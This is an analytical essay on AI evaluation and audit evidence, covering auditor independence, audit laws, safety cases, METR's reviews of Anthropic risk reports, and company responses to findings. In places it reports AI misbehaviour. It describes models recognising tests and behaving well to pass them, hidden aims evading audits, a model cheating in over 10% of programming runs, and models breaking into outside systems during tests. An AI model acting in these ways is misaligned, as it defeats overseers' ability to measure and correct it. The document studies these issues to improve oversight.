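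Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to get useful results from the access that companies have promised, since a promise of access is not reassuring in itself.

Deep access makes a clean audit result stronger evidence only if the auditors use it. Suppose an audit with ordinary access catches 30% of faulty models, and one that makes full use of deep access catches 80%. If neither ever flags a sound model, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. A reader who started with even odds should then put the chance of a fault at 41% after the first audit and 17% after the second. If the auditors have deep access but run only the tests they would have run without it, the chance is still 41%.

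The planted-fault exercises give mixed evidence on whether more access helps auditors. The one team without the training data failed, but some of AuditBench's extra tools made the auditing agent less successful. A report should therefore describe how the auditors used their access. A statement that they had access to the training logs is weak evidence. The report is more useful if it says that they read, for example, 400 logs chosen at random, what they were looking for, and how often they found it. Readers should also check whether the company refused any requests. If auditors asked for records of past incidents and didn't get them, a clean finding about incidents deserves little weight.

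### What evaluation reports leave out

Many reports don't include this information. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard way to supply it, as a separate document or as part of an existing report. They drew up a list of items to report from 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews with experts. They scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025 against the list, giving each item 2 for a full account, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none.

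| Item | What a reader should be able to find out | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise, background and track record | 0.75 |
| What | Which system they tested, for what purpose, and what would make the result out of date | 1.25 |
| How | How they ran the tests, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | What they could see, and how much time, money and computing power they had | 0.35 |
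| Integrity | Who chose them, who paid them, and on what terms | 0.15 |
| Review | Whether anyone independent checked the work, and how to report a mistake | 1.10 |

An audit card should also state the auditors' justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout. Reports averaged 1.10 for justifications and 1.30 for limitations, but only 0.56 for assumptions. This gap is serious because assumptions often connect a test to a claim about real use. For instance, auditors might assume that a model that fails a set of hacking exercises can't help a skilled criminal, and readers can't question that assumption if the auditors don't state it.

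The reports scored lowest on access and integrity, which readers need to know about to judge the auditor. Of the 20 reports, 13 gave no information about access and 17 gave none about how the auditors were chosen or paid. No report fully covered either. All seven reports from outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, scored zero for integrity, and the three that scored above zero came from developers. Outside evaluators may well have been more independent than the developers' own staff, but their reports didn't include the information readers would need to check this.

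These scores measure only how fully a report describes its methods. A report would get full marks for the item on independent review by stating that there was none and explaining why. A badly designed evaluation can therefore have a better audit card than a good one. The scores also depend on the judgement of Staufer and colleagues, and reporting may have improved since early 2025.

### Who controls the findings

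A company that decides which results to publish can make a weak audit look reassuring. Suppose an audit catches a faulty model half the time and never flags a sound one. A single clean result is then half as likely from a faulty model as from a sound one, a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If the company commissions five independent audits and publishes only one clean result, a faulty model will get at least one clean result 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). The published result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.97, so it provides almost no evidence that the model is sound, even if the auditors did honest work.

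Companies can influence what readers learn without going this far. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that grant access to non-public information usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An audit may also give the company time to fix problems before the report comes out, so a favourable report may describe the repaired system without showing what condition it was in when the audit began.

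Abdu and Jacobs (2026) describe a broader conflict of interest. The companies that build and sell AI also help design and promote its evaluations, and the same results serve as marketing, a form of governance, and evidence for or against regulation.

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations set out safeguards in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like that of its staff. The letter has five conditions:

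1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and don't make any payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them disclose where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and only for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
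4. The company can't punish evaluators for unflattering findings by suing them or cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff, except where customers' and other outsiders' data need protection.

Some of the signatories work for evaluation organisations that would benefit from these conditions. The conditions are still sensible, because each removes one way for a company to influence what the public hears. The second, for example, makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result by choosing the one evaluator who disagreed with it. But none requires evaluators to show how often their methods catch a known fault, so an evaluator could meet all five and still miss most dangerous models. The signatories describe the list as incomplete, and regard embedded evaluation as one part of oversight,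 alongside wider access for independent researchers.

The first condition is also harder to apply than it looks. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. This free use wasn't a fee, and nothing suggests that it depended on METR's findings. Still, an evaluator that can't afford such an investigation without the company's help has a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR also used a model from the same family as the one involved in the break-in, so the two models may share some blind spots.

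### Whether it matters who pays the auditor

The best evidence on this question comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required many factories to have their pollution audited, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested another system over two years with 473 factories, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half the factories, chosen at random, continued under the old rules. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

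- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent teams measured the pollution again at a random sample of the places where the auditors had taken readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, the average factory under the new rules would have polluted less than about 58% of factories under the old ones.

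The old audits gave almost no information. Out of every 100 factories, 59 broke the limit and auditors reported seven. If all seven were among the 59, then 52 of the 93 factories that passed also broke the limit. A factory that passed therefore had a 56% chance of being over the limit, compared with 59% before the audit. The likelihood ratio of a pass was 52/59, or 0.88.

This is strong evidence that how a regulator organises auditing can affect whether auditors tell the truth. It is weaker evidence about payment alone, because the four changes were made together and the repeat measurements might have improved honesty even if factories had kept paying the auditors. The evidence supports the conclusion that auditors become more accurate when the company they audit no longer chooses or pays them and someone else checks their work.

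The result also casts doubt on a common safeguard, the rule that a company may not make an auditor's fee depend on the findings. Even under such a rule, an auditor may be lenient in the hope that the company will hire them again.

How far the result applies to AI depends on which changes a regulator could copy. A central fund would be fairly easy. Illinois already lets a state agency charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of running its new AI law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), and a similar levy could pay for audits. Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had enough auditors with similar skills to assign them at random, whereas only a handful of organisations can audit a frontier model. One may be best at biology and another at cybersecurity, and they all depend on the same few companies for access.

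The repeat measurements would be hardest to copy, because no one can measure a model's hidden aims the way a second team can take another reading at the same chimney. A regulator could rerun a sample of an auditor's tests, which would expose invented or careless results. It could also give auditors some models with planted faults, without telling them which ones, and base part of their pay on how many of the faults they find and how few sound models they flag. This would check the auditors' skill as well as their honesty.

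Some AI evaluators may also be much less inclined to falsify a result than the Gujarat auditors, who were paid by the factories they inspected. These evaluators are nonprofits or government bodies with public reputations to protect. But they still have reasons to avoid offending a company that can withdraw their access, and they might choose a narrower question or softer wording. So the direction of the Gujarat result probably carries over to AI, but the 80% figure doesn't.

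Brundage and colleagues recommend several measures that would address the same problem. They want disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between auditing and the AI industry. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. The new body would be the closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat measurements if it re-examined a sample of audits instead of only reading the paperwork.

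### What the rules require

By December 2026, Illinois and California had passed laws about AI audits, and the European Union had a code of practice covering evaluations. A rule can require an audit, set standards for auditors, or set a standard for the evidence. The table shows which of these each rule does.

| Rule | Does a developer need an outside audit or evaluation? | Does it set standards for auditors? | Does it set a standard of evidence? |
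|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit law | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes, on competence, money and access | Only a general reference to auditing standards |
| California SB 813 | No | Yes, for organisations that seek state approval | Not yet |
| California AB 1405 | No | Yes, from 2029 | No |
| EU code of practice | Usually, if the developer has signed | Yes, in general terms | Yes, but without numbers |

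Illinois has the strictest audit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's main safety requirements. The auditor must have relevant expertise and access to all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Levi and colleagues note that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. A developer that doesn't commission one faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the requirement covers.

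The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the old rules. It also publishes the report, and may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. State officials also receive a redacted copy.

The audit mainly checks whether the developer has followed the rules, which include writing a safety framework and complying with it. The developer decides in that framework which capabilities count as dangerous and how to test for them. If it promises to run 500 test prompts before each release and does so, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance, even though 500 prompts with no harmful responses can't rule out a harm rate of 1 in 200. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but it doesn't define the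 phrase, which comes from financial accounting.

The Illinois reports may contain more useful information than most earlier ones. Auditors must name the people involved, describe their methods and the information they reviewed, disclose conflicts of interest, and assess the developer's internal controls. These requirements cover much of what Staufer and colleagues found missing. The reports don't have to state the auditor's fee or why the developer chose that auditor.

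California's *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must submit the tests, measures and methods they intend to use. The organisations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. The law explicitly doesn't require any developer to use one of them. Developers may have some incentive to do so, because an audit that follows a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI, though it doesn't settle the case.

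Under an earlier version of the bill, a commission would have written minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards for audits, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments in August that removed the commission and the instruction to develop those standards. The state agency must still consider existing standards and convene working groups, which may eventually agree on what counts as good evidence.

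California's second law regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state will set up a public register by January 2029, and after that only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers. They must avoid relationships that would impair their independence and sign a statement that they followed the law. The public can report misconduct, which can lead to removal from the register. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could hope for a job offer soon afterwards.

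The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a standard of evidence. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree that their evaluations of the most serious risks will be sound under the conditions tested, informative about behaviour outside the test, and reproducible. They also agree to try hard enough to draw out a model's abilities, including any it might be hiding. These commitments address several of the weaknesses that make clean results misleading, but the code sets no minimum catch rate or maximum false-positive rate.

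The code's provisions on outside evaluators are similarly general. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) cites AVERI, the auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, as holding that signatories must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues note that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. One company could give evaluators two weeks with a public version of its model, another could give them six months with its training records, and both could argue that they had complied.

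## Combining several results into one judgement of risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model may have capability tests, an audit, monitoring records and a list of safeguards. None of these alone shows how dangerous the model is, so someone has to combine them. In other dangerous industries, engineers do this with a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and health care, high-rise building and the car industry have since adopted it.

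A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test. For example, the claim that a model won't sabotage its developer's safety research might rest on three others: the model has no lasting wish to do so, it isn't skilled enough to do so unnoticed, and monitors would catch it in time. An audit could support the first, capability tests the second, and trials with planted faults the third. Safety cases often include a diagram of the argument, so that readers can see which claims would lose support if a piece of evidence turned out to be wrong.

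Anthropic's risk reports are similar documents. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they avoided the term "safety case" because they weren't arguing that the risk had met a level set in advance. A reader of a risk report therefore has to decide separately whether that much risk is acceptable.

Companies that build products on frontier models also need to argue that their own systems are under control. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that a safety case for the model itself would help these companies make that argument. Frontier developers don't currently provide one.

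### Why results can't simply be multiplied

Suppose a model passes three tests, and each clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. If the tests are independent, the ratios multiply to 0.001. A reader who started with even odds should then put the chance of a fault at about 0.1%.

But suppose the developer measured those ratios on planted-fault models that never recognised the tests, whereas 30% of the faulty models that arise by accident would recognise all three and behave well throughout. The other 70% have a one-in-ten chance of passing each test. If sound models always pass, the combined ratio is:

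0.30 + 0.70 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.30

The chance of a fault is now 23%, more than 200 times the first answer. Nearly all the evidence comes from the first clean result, which has a ratio of 0.37 (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.1). Most faulty models that pass the first test can recognise tests, so they will pass the next one too. The second clean result therefore has a ratio of 0.83 and the third 0.98.

A fourth test of the same kind would leave the combined ratio at 0.30. A much cruder test could halve it to 0.15 if it caught half of all faulty models, whether or not they recognised the other tests. A developer adding to a set of clean results should therefore look for a method that fails for different reasons from the existing tests, even if it is less accurate.

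Developers can estimate some of this overlap in what tests miss by running every test on the same set of models with deliberately planted faults. If two tests each miss the faults in 10 of 50 models, independent tests would both miss about two of the 50, while tests with identical blind spots would both miss the same 10. However, this method can't reveal overlap caused by models recognising that they are being tested if none of the models with planted faults do so.

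OpenAI combines three kinds of evidence about alignment: fixed tests for known problems, observation during training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. It argues that the three together are stronger evidence than any one alone, which is true as long as they don't share a weakness. Records of real use complement tests well because they contain no test for the model to recognise. But if one AI judge grades all three, it can miss the same deception in each.

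A weakness shared by several tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Readers who know that several tests share a bias may not know whether it makes the model look better or worse.

The claims in a written argument can depend on one another in the same way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. Several later claims rest partly on Anthropic having seen no signs of serious misalignment, which is reassuring only if a misaligned model would have left signs. If the first claim is wrong, those claims all become much weaker together. Anthropic lists this possibility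 first among the report's limitations.

### Anthropic's case under outside review

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports repeatedly, so readers can see how one company's argument held up. It covered sabotage by AI models in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the latter completed in March. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about models that automate research and development (R&D). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

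| Review | What Anthropic claimed | Main evidence | What METR accepted | What METR rejected or doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose a very low risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe | Capability tests, an alignment audit, planted-fault trials, behaviour in use, safeguards | The conclusion, including a low rating for each of nine routes to catastrophe | That the audit was largely unaffected by evaluation awareness, and that Opus 4 would need written reasoning to hide its aims |
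| March 2026 | The same risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | An alignment assessment, a staff survey, safeguards | The conclusion | That the assessment would expose hidden aims, and that the survey put a limit on the model's abilities |
| May 2026 | The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D is very low | A staff survey | The conclusion, because of evidence from elsewhere | That Anthropic's evidence supported it |
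| October 2026 | The risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low | The record of earlier models, an alignment assessment, monitoring | The conclusion, as a best guess | That the evidence could confidently rule out misalignment |

The staff survey was among the weakest evidence. In the report that METR reviewed in March, Anthropic wrote that none of 16 employees believed Opus 4.6, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR was unsure how much the follow-up had pressured them to do so.

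In May, METR concluded that the survey results it reviewed gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A larger sample would fix only some of these problems. To calculate a likelihood ratio, readers would need to know how the same staff would have answered if the model did have the ability, and nobody has measured that.

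In 2025 Anthropic's alignment evidence included the exercise in which auditing teams looked for a model's hidden fondness for features such as chocolate in recipes. METR wasn't surprised that auditors had caught such broad and easily triggered behaviour, and thought this was little evidence that they would catch subtler or rarer faults. By March 2026 METR also had examples of misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed. Opus 4.6, for instance, cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks. METR reasoned that an assessment that missed this cheating might also have missed other faults, though cheating on a task is very different from planning to sabotage a company.

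METR's questions sometimes changed the evidence. In 2025 it sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the argument depended on. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide misconduct. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also got permission to check the answers in private interviews with staff, but had done only one by the time it published.

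### Agreeing with a conclusion without accepting the evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic in all four reviews, but saying only that is misleading. In May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. It agreed because its own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate R&D in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. Readers can therefore cite the review as support for Anthropic's conclusion, but not for the argument Anthropic gave for it.

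A reader can finish a report believing that the risk is low even if the report provides little evidence of that. For example, if the reader initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous, and the report's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, the chance falls only to about 0.9%.

A judgement of risk also depends on the evidence available when it is made. METR said in March that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already spent weeks in public use without major incidents. This is sensible reasoning about the risk in March, but Anthropic's decision to release the model could rest only on evidence available before the release. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reached a similarly divided verdict in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He judged that Anthropic was right to release the model with the safeguards it had, but that the company's process for making such decisions was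 breaking down.

An absence of known incidents also depends on how hard people have looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts in July for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth case in August while collecting material for METR. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and dated from January, before METR's March review. METR was still correct about public use, because the incident happened in a test, but neither METR nor Anthropic appears to have known about it at the time of the review.

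Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is a useful check, but four out of four is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 40%, by the calculation used earlier for perfect scores. Anthropic also knew about these cases when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than unknown ones.

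By October 2026, METR's agreement that the risk was low depended mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

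A conclusion that risk is low because models have limited capabilities stops holding as they improve, whereas one based on good safeguards might last longer. If Anthropic's methods would give the same reassuring results when the risk was higher, those results have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and are only weak evidence that the risk is low. The October review also has limits. It describes itself as relatively lightweight and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

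METR's four agreements are not four independent confirmations. Its judgement that models had limited capability also made it less worried about weak alignment evidence in 2025, so if it has been underestimating what models can do, several of its conclusions could be wrong together.

In its May review, METR also objected that Anthropic's argument about R&D considered full automation but overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before then. METR kept this objection in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took planned revisions into account. In August Anthropic reported that it hadn't reached its warning threshold, which was progress at twice the pace from before AI began to speed it up. In November METR agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk had been low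 in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

That judgement drew on much deeper access, described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. Anthropic's threshold uses a different measure, so this doubling over one year doesn't prove that the company had crossed it.

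Readers can't check METR's assessment and have to trust it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster. His concern is reasonable. METR was at least free to say how much was missing, which the terms of many audits might not allow.

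### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

One confirmed success can be enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability. Ruling the capability out requires showing that the model lacks it, or at least that the chance it has it is acceptably small. Many results are inconclusive, and the decision then depends on who has to prove what.

Suppose the tests leave a 30% chance that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A policy that requires safeguards only once the developer is 90% sure of the danger would allow the model's release without them, but a policy that requires safeguards unless the chance is below 5% would not. The two policies lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence whenever the chance is between 5% and 90%.

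In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with better protection against theft of the model's weights. It applied these measures because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model was capable enough to require them under its policy. It had not determined that the model was that capable, and it ruled out the need for the next level of protection.

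One reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that wrongly leaving out a safeguard usually does far more harm than adding an unnecessary one, which affects how much evidence a decision needs. Another is that a developer can save money by running weak tests if safeguards are required only after a test finds a danger, but has a reason to pay for better tests if safeguards are required until tests rule the danger out. The developer is also usually in the best position to produce the evidence, because it has the model, the training records and the staff who understand them.

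Requiring developers to rule out dangerous capabilities only works if the standard of evidence is demanding. A developer that accepts a survey of 16 employees as proof that a capability is absent is not really meeting the requirement. In March 2026, METR recommended more rigorous ways to rule out dangerous capabilities and said it was still feasible to design tests that would establish an upper limit on current models' capabilities.

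The main objection is that for some dangers, such as hidden hostile aims, no available test could supply the proof. An audit with a perfect score on 20 planted-fault models could still have a sensitivity as low as 83%, so even if it never flags a sound model, a clean result could have a likelihood ratio as high as 0.17. A reader who started with even odds couldn't be sure that the chance of hidden aims had fallen below about 14%. If the policy requires that chance to be below 5%, a perfect score on the largest feasible exercise may not be enough. Doubts about whether planted faults resemble natural ones make the proof even harder.

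An impossible standard may also not survive commercial pressure. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes criticism by Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, that version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, and concludes that the policy depends on trust. Both sides have a point, since a company that promises to stop until it has unobtainable evidence will probably break the promise, and a company that can revise its standard whenever the evidence falls short hasn't accepted a burden of proof.

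The objection that nobody can prove a danger is absent is much stronger against a ban than against a safeguard. If failing to rule out a danger means that a developer must screen requests or watch a model more closely, the developer can comply without that proof. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says that keeping missed dangers very rare in biology means accepting many false alarms, enough that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are. This hinders useful research, but the developer can measure the harm and reduce it. A rule that stops all release until someone proves the absence of hidden aims could amount to a permanent ban, and a regulator who wants one should argue for it openly.

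Developers could also state in advance what result would rule out a danger. METR complained in March 2026 that Anthropic had never specified what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would be incompatible with a model having dangerous aims. If no achievable result would settle the question, the developer should say so before testing begins. Barrett and colleagues observe that knowing we cannot understand a very advanced AI system may itself be useful.

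### Criticisms of safety cases and of numbers in them

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, and may collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. This has happened in other industries. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case and blamed them partly on a widespread assumption that an aircraft with such a long flying record must be safe. Readers of AI risk reports should be equally wary of a good record that covers only a few weeks.

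Defenders of safety cases can reply that a written argument gives outsiders specific claims to challenge. An early version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic revised its report, METR's final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues. Some of the improvement could be in the wording rather than the evidence, but the correction about training pressure was factual. Someone other than the developer can also write the assessment. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote its own account of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

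Another criticism is that the argument may be out of date by the time anyone checks it. In older industries, engineers maintain a safety case throughout a system's life. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, and Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on 20 October, more than three months later. Publishing new reports every three to six months, as Anthropic's policy provides, reduces the problem. Listing the changes that would invalidate the conclusion, such as a large jump in capability or a new way of using the model, would help more, because the developer could act on them between reports.

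Anyone who gives an exact probability for a conclusion that rests on several claims is assuming something about how those claims depend on one another, whether or not they say so. Suppose a conclusion requires eight claims to be true, and the developer is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If their dependence is unknown, the chance could be anywhere from 60%, if at most one claim can be false, to 95%, if the claims are either all true or all false.

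A very low risk estimate can also be less trustworthy than the argument behind it. If a safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is one in 1,000, then the overall risk is about one in 91,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible mistake. More testing within the same argument would do little to lower it, but an independent team looking for mistakes might.

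These good reasons to distrust a precise figure also apply to verbal ratings, where the problems are harder to notice. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of one misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of the cybersecurity incidents. Readers learn that the estimated risk went up, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold. Two readers could also agree with "low" while imagining very different chances of disaster.

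A range with stated assumptions would be more informative than a single figure or an adjective. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to make clear which evidence would change its conclusion if that evidence proved wrong, and to make more predictions about its models' performance in advance. A developer can do both without claiming to know the exact probability of a catastrophe, and outsiders can later check the predictions.

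## Finding out whether evaluations and audits reduce harm

An accurate test reduces harm only if it leads somebody to make a change that works. Testers have to find the fault and report it to the developer. The developer then has to believe the report, decide to act and finish a repair, and the repair has to work. The table follows 1,000 faults through these steps, using made-up percentages. Each percentage is the share of the remaining faults that get through that step.

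| Step | Share that get through | Faults left |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find the fault | 90% | 900 |
| Testers report it to the developer | 90% | 810 |
| The developer believes the report | 80% | 648 |
| The developer decides to act | 50% | 324 |
| The developer finishes a repair | 80% | 259 |
| The repair works | 70% | 181 |

The test catches 90% of the faults, but only 18% end up repaired. A test that caught 99% would lead to about 18 more repairs. Persuading the developer to act on 90% of the reports it believes, instead of 50%, would lead to about 145 more.

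The share of faults repaired can differ from the share of harm prevented. If 100 of the 1,000 faults cause 90% of the harm, and the developer always acts on credible reports of those 100, the same chain prevents about 34% of the harm. An audit's effect includes only the repairs that wouldn't have happened without it. If the developer would have found and repaired a third of the 181 anyway, the audit was responsible for about 121.

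Several of these steps look weak in practice. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, explain that independent researchers lack legal protection and a system for reporting what they find. As a result, many don't report flaws at all, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. They propose a central body that would send each report to every affected company.

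Outsiders also have to take many results on trust. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy 90% for its promises to share evaluation results, but only 50% for third-party replication, which the policy didn't require. Even a finding that everyone believes can fail to lead to action. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the safety frameworks of five leading companies sometimes lack numerical thresholds and don't always make clear who has the authority to decide.

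### How often companies publicly respond

Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026), in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, looked for public evidence that AI companies act on what outsiders find. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and sorted the findings:

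| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a documented company response | 25 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 |

Casper and colleagues counted a finding as adverse if it was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and described a possible safety hazard. They used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what was a hazard, which makes it harder for a company to object that it was judged by someone else's standards. They also set the criteria for significant risk in advance.

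A company's response counted only if it was specific and proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the response publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. By this standard, 86% of the significant-risk findings had no response.

Companies may have acted on more than the 14% of findings that have a documented response, because a company that repaired a flaw quietly, or announced the repair without mentioning the evaluator, would count as not having responded. The share they acted on could be 14%, if they documented and attributed every action, or 70%, if they did so for only a fifth. Companies can have good reasons for not publicizing repairs, since describing a repair to a safeguard may help attackers get round it.

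It is difficult to tell whether an evaluation led a company to improve its safeguards, even when the company comments in public. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* covers a report by Vals, an independent evaluator, on how models from eight companies behaved in simulated military scenarios. Anthropic said it was already developing additional safeguards before the report. If so, outsiders can't tell whether the report made that work more urgent or changed nothing.

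The 14% is also weak evidence of how many faults companies successfully repaired, because a documented repair may not work. Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers *consistently* respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify.

They also looked for effects on policy and found some for 40 of the 211 adverse findings. Only one of those 40 cases involved binding action. Governments usually publish binding rules, so unrecorded action is a less likely explanation here. But a finding can influence a law that never cites it.

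### Faults that companies did repair

Testing by some government bodies has clearly led to fixes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again. This continued until OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

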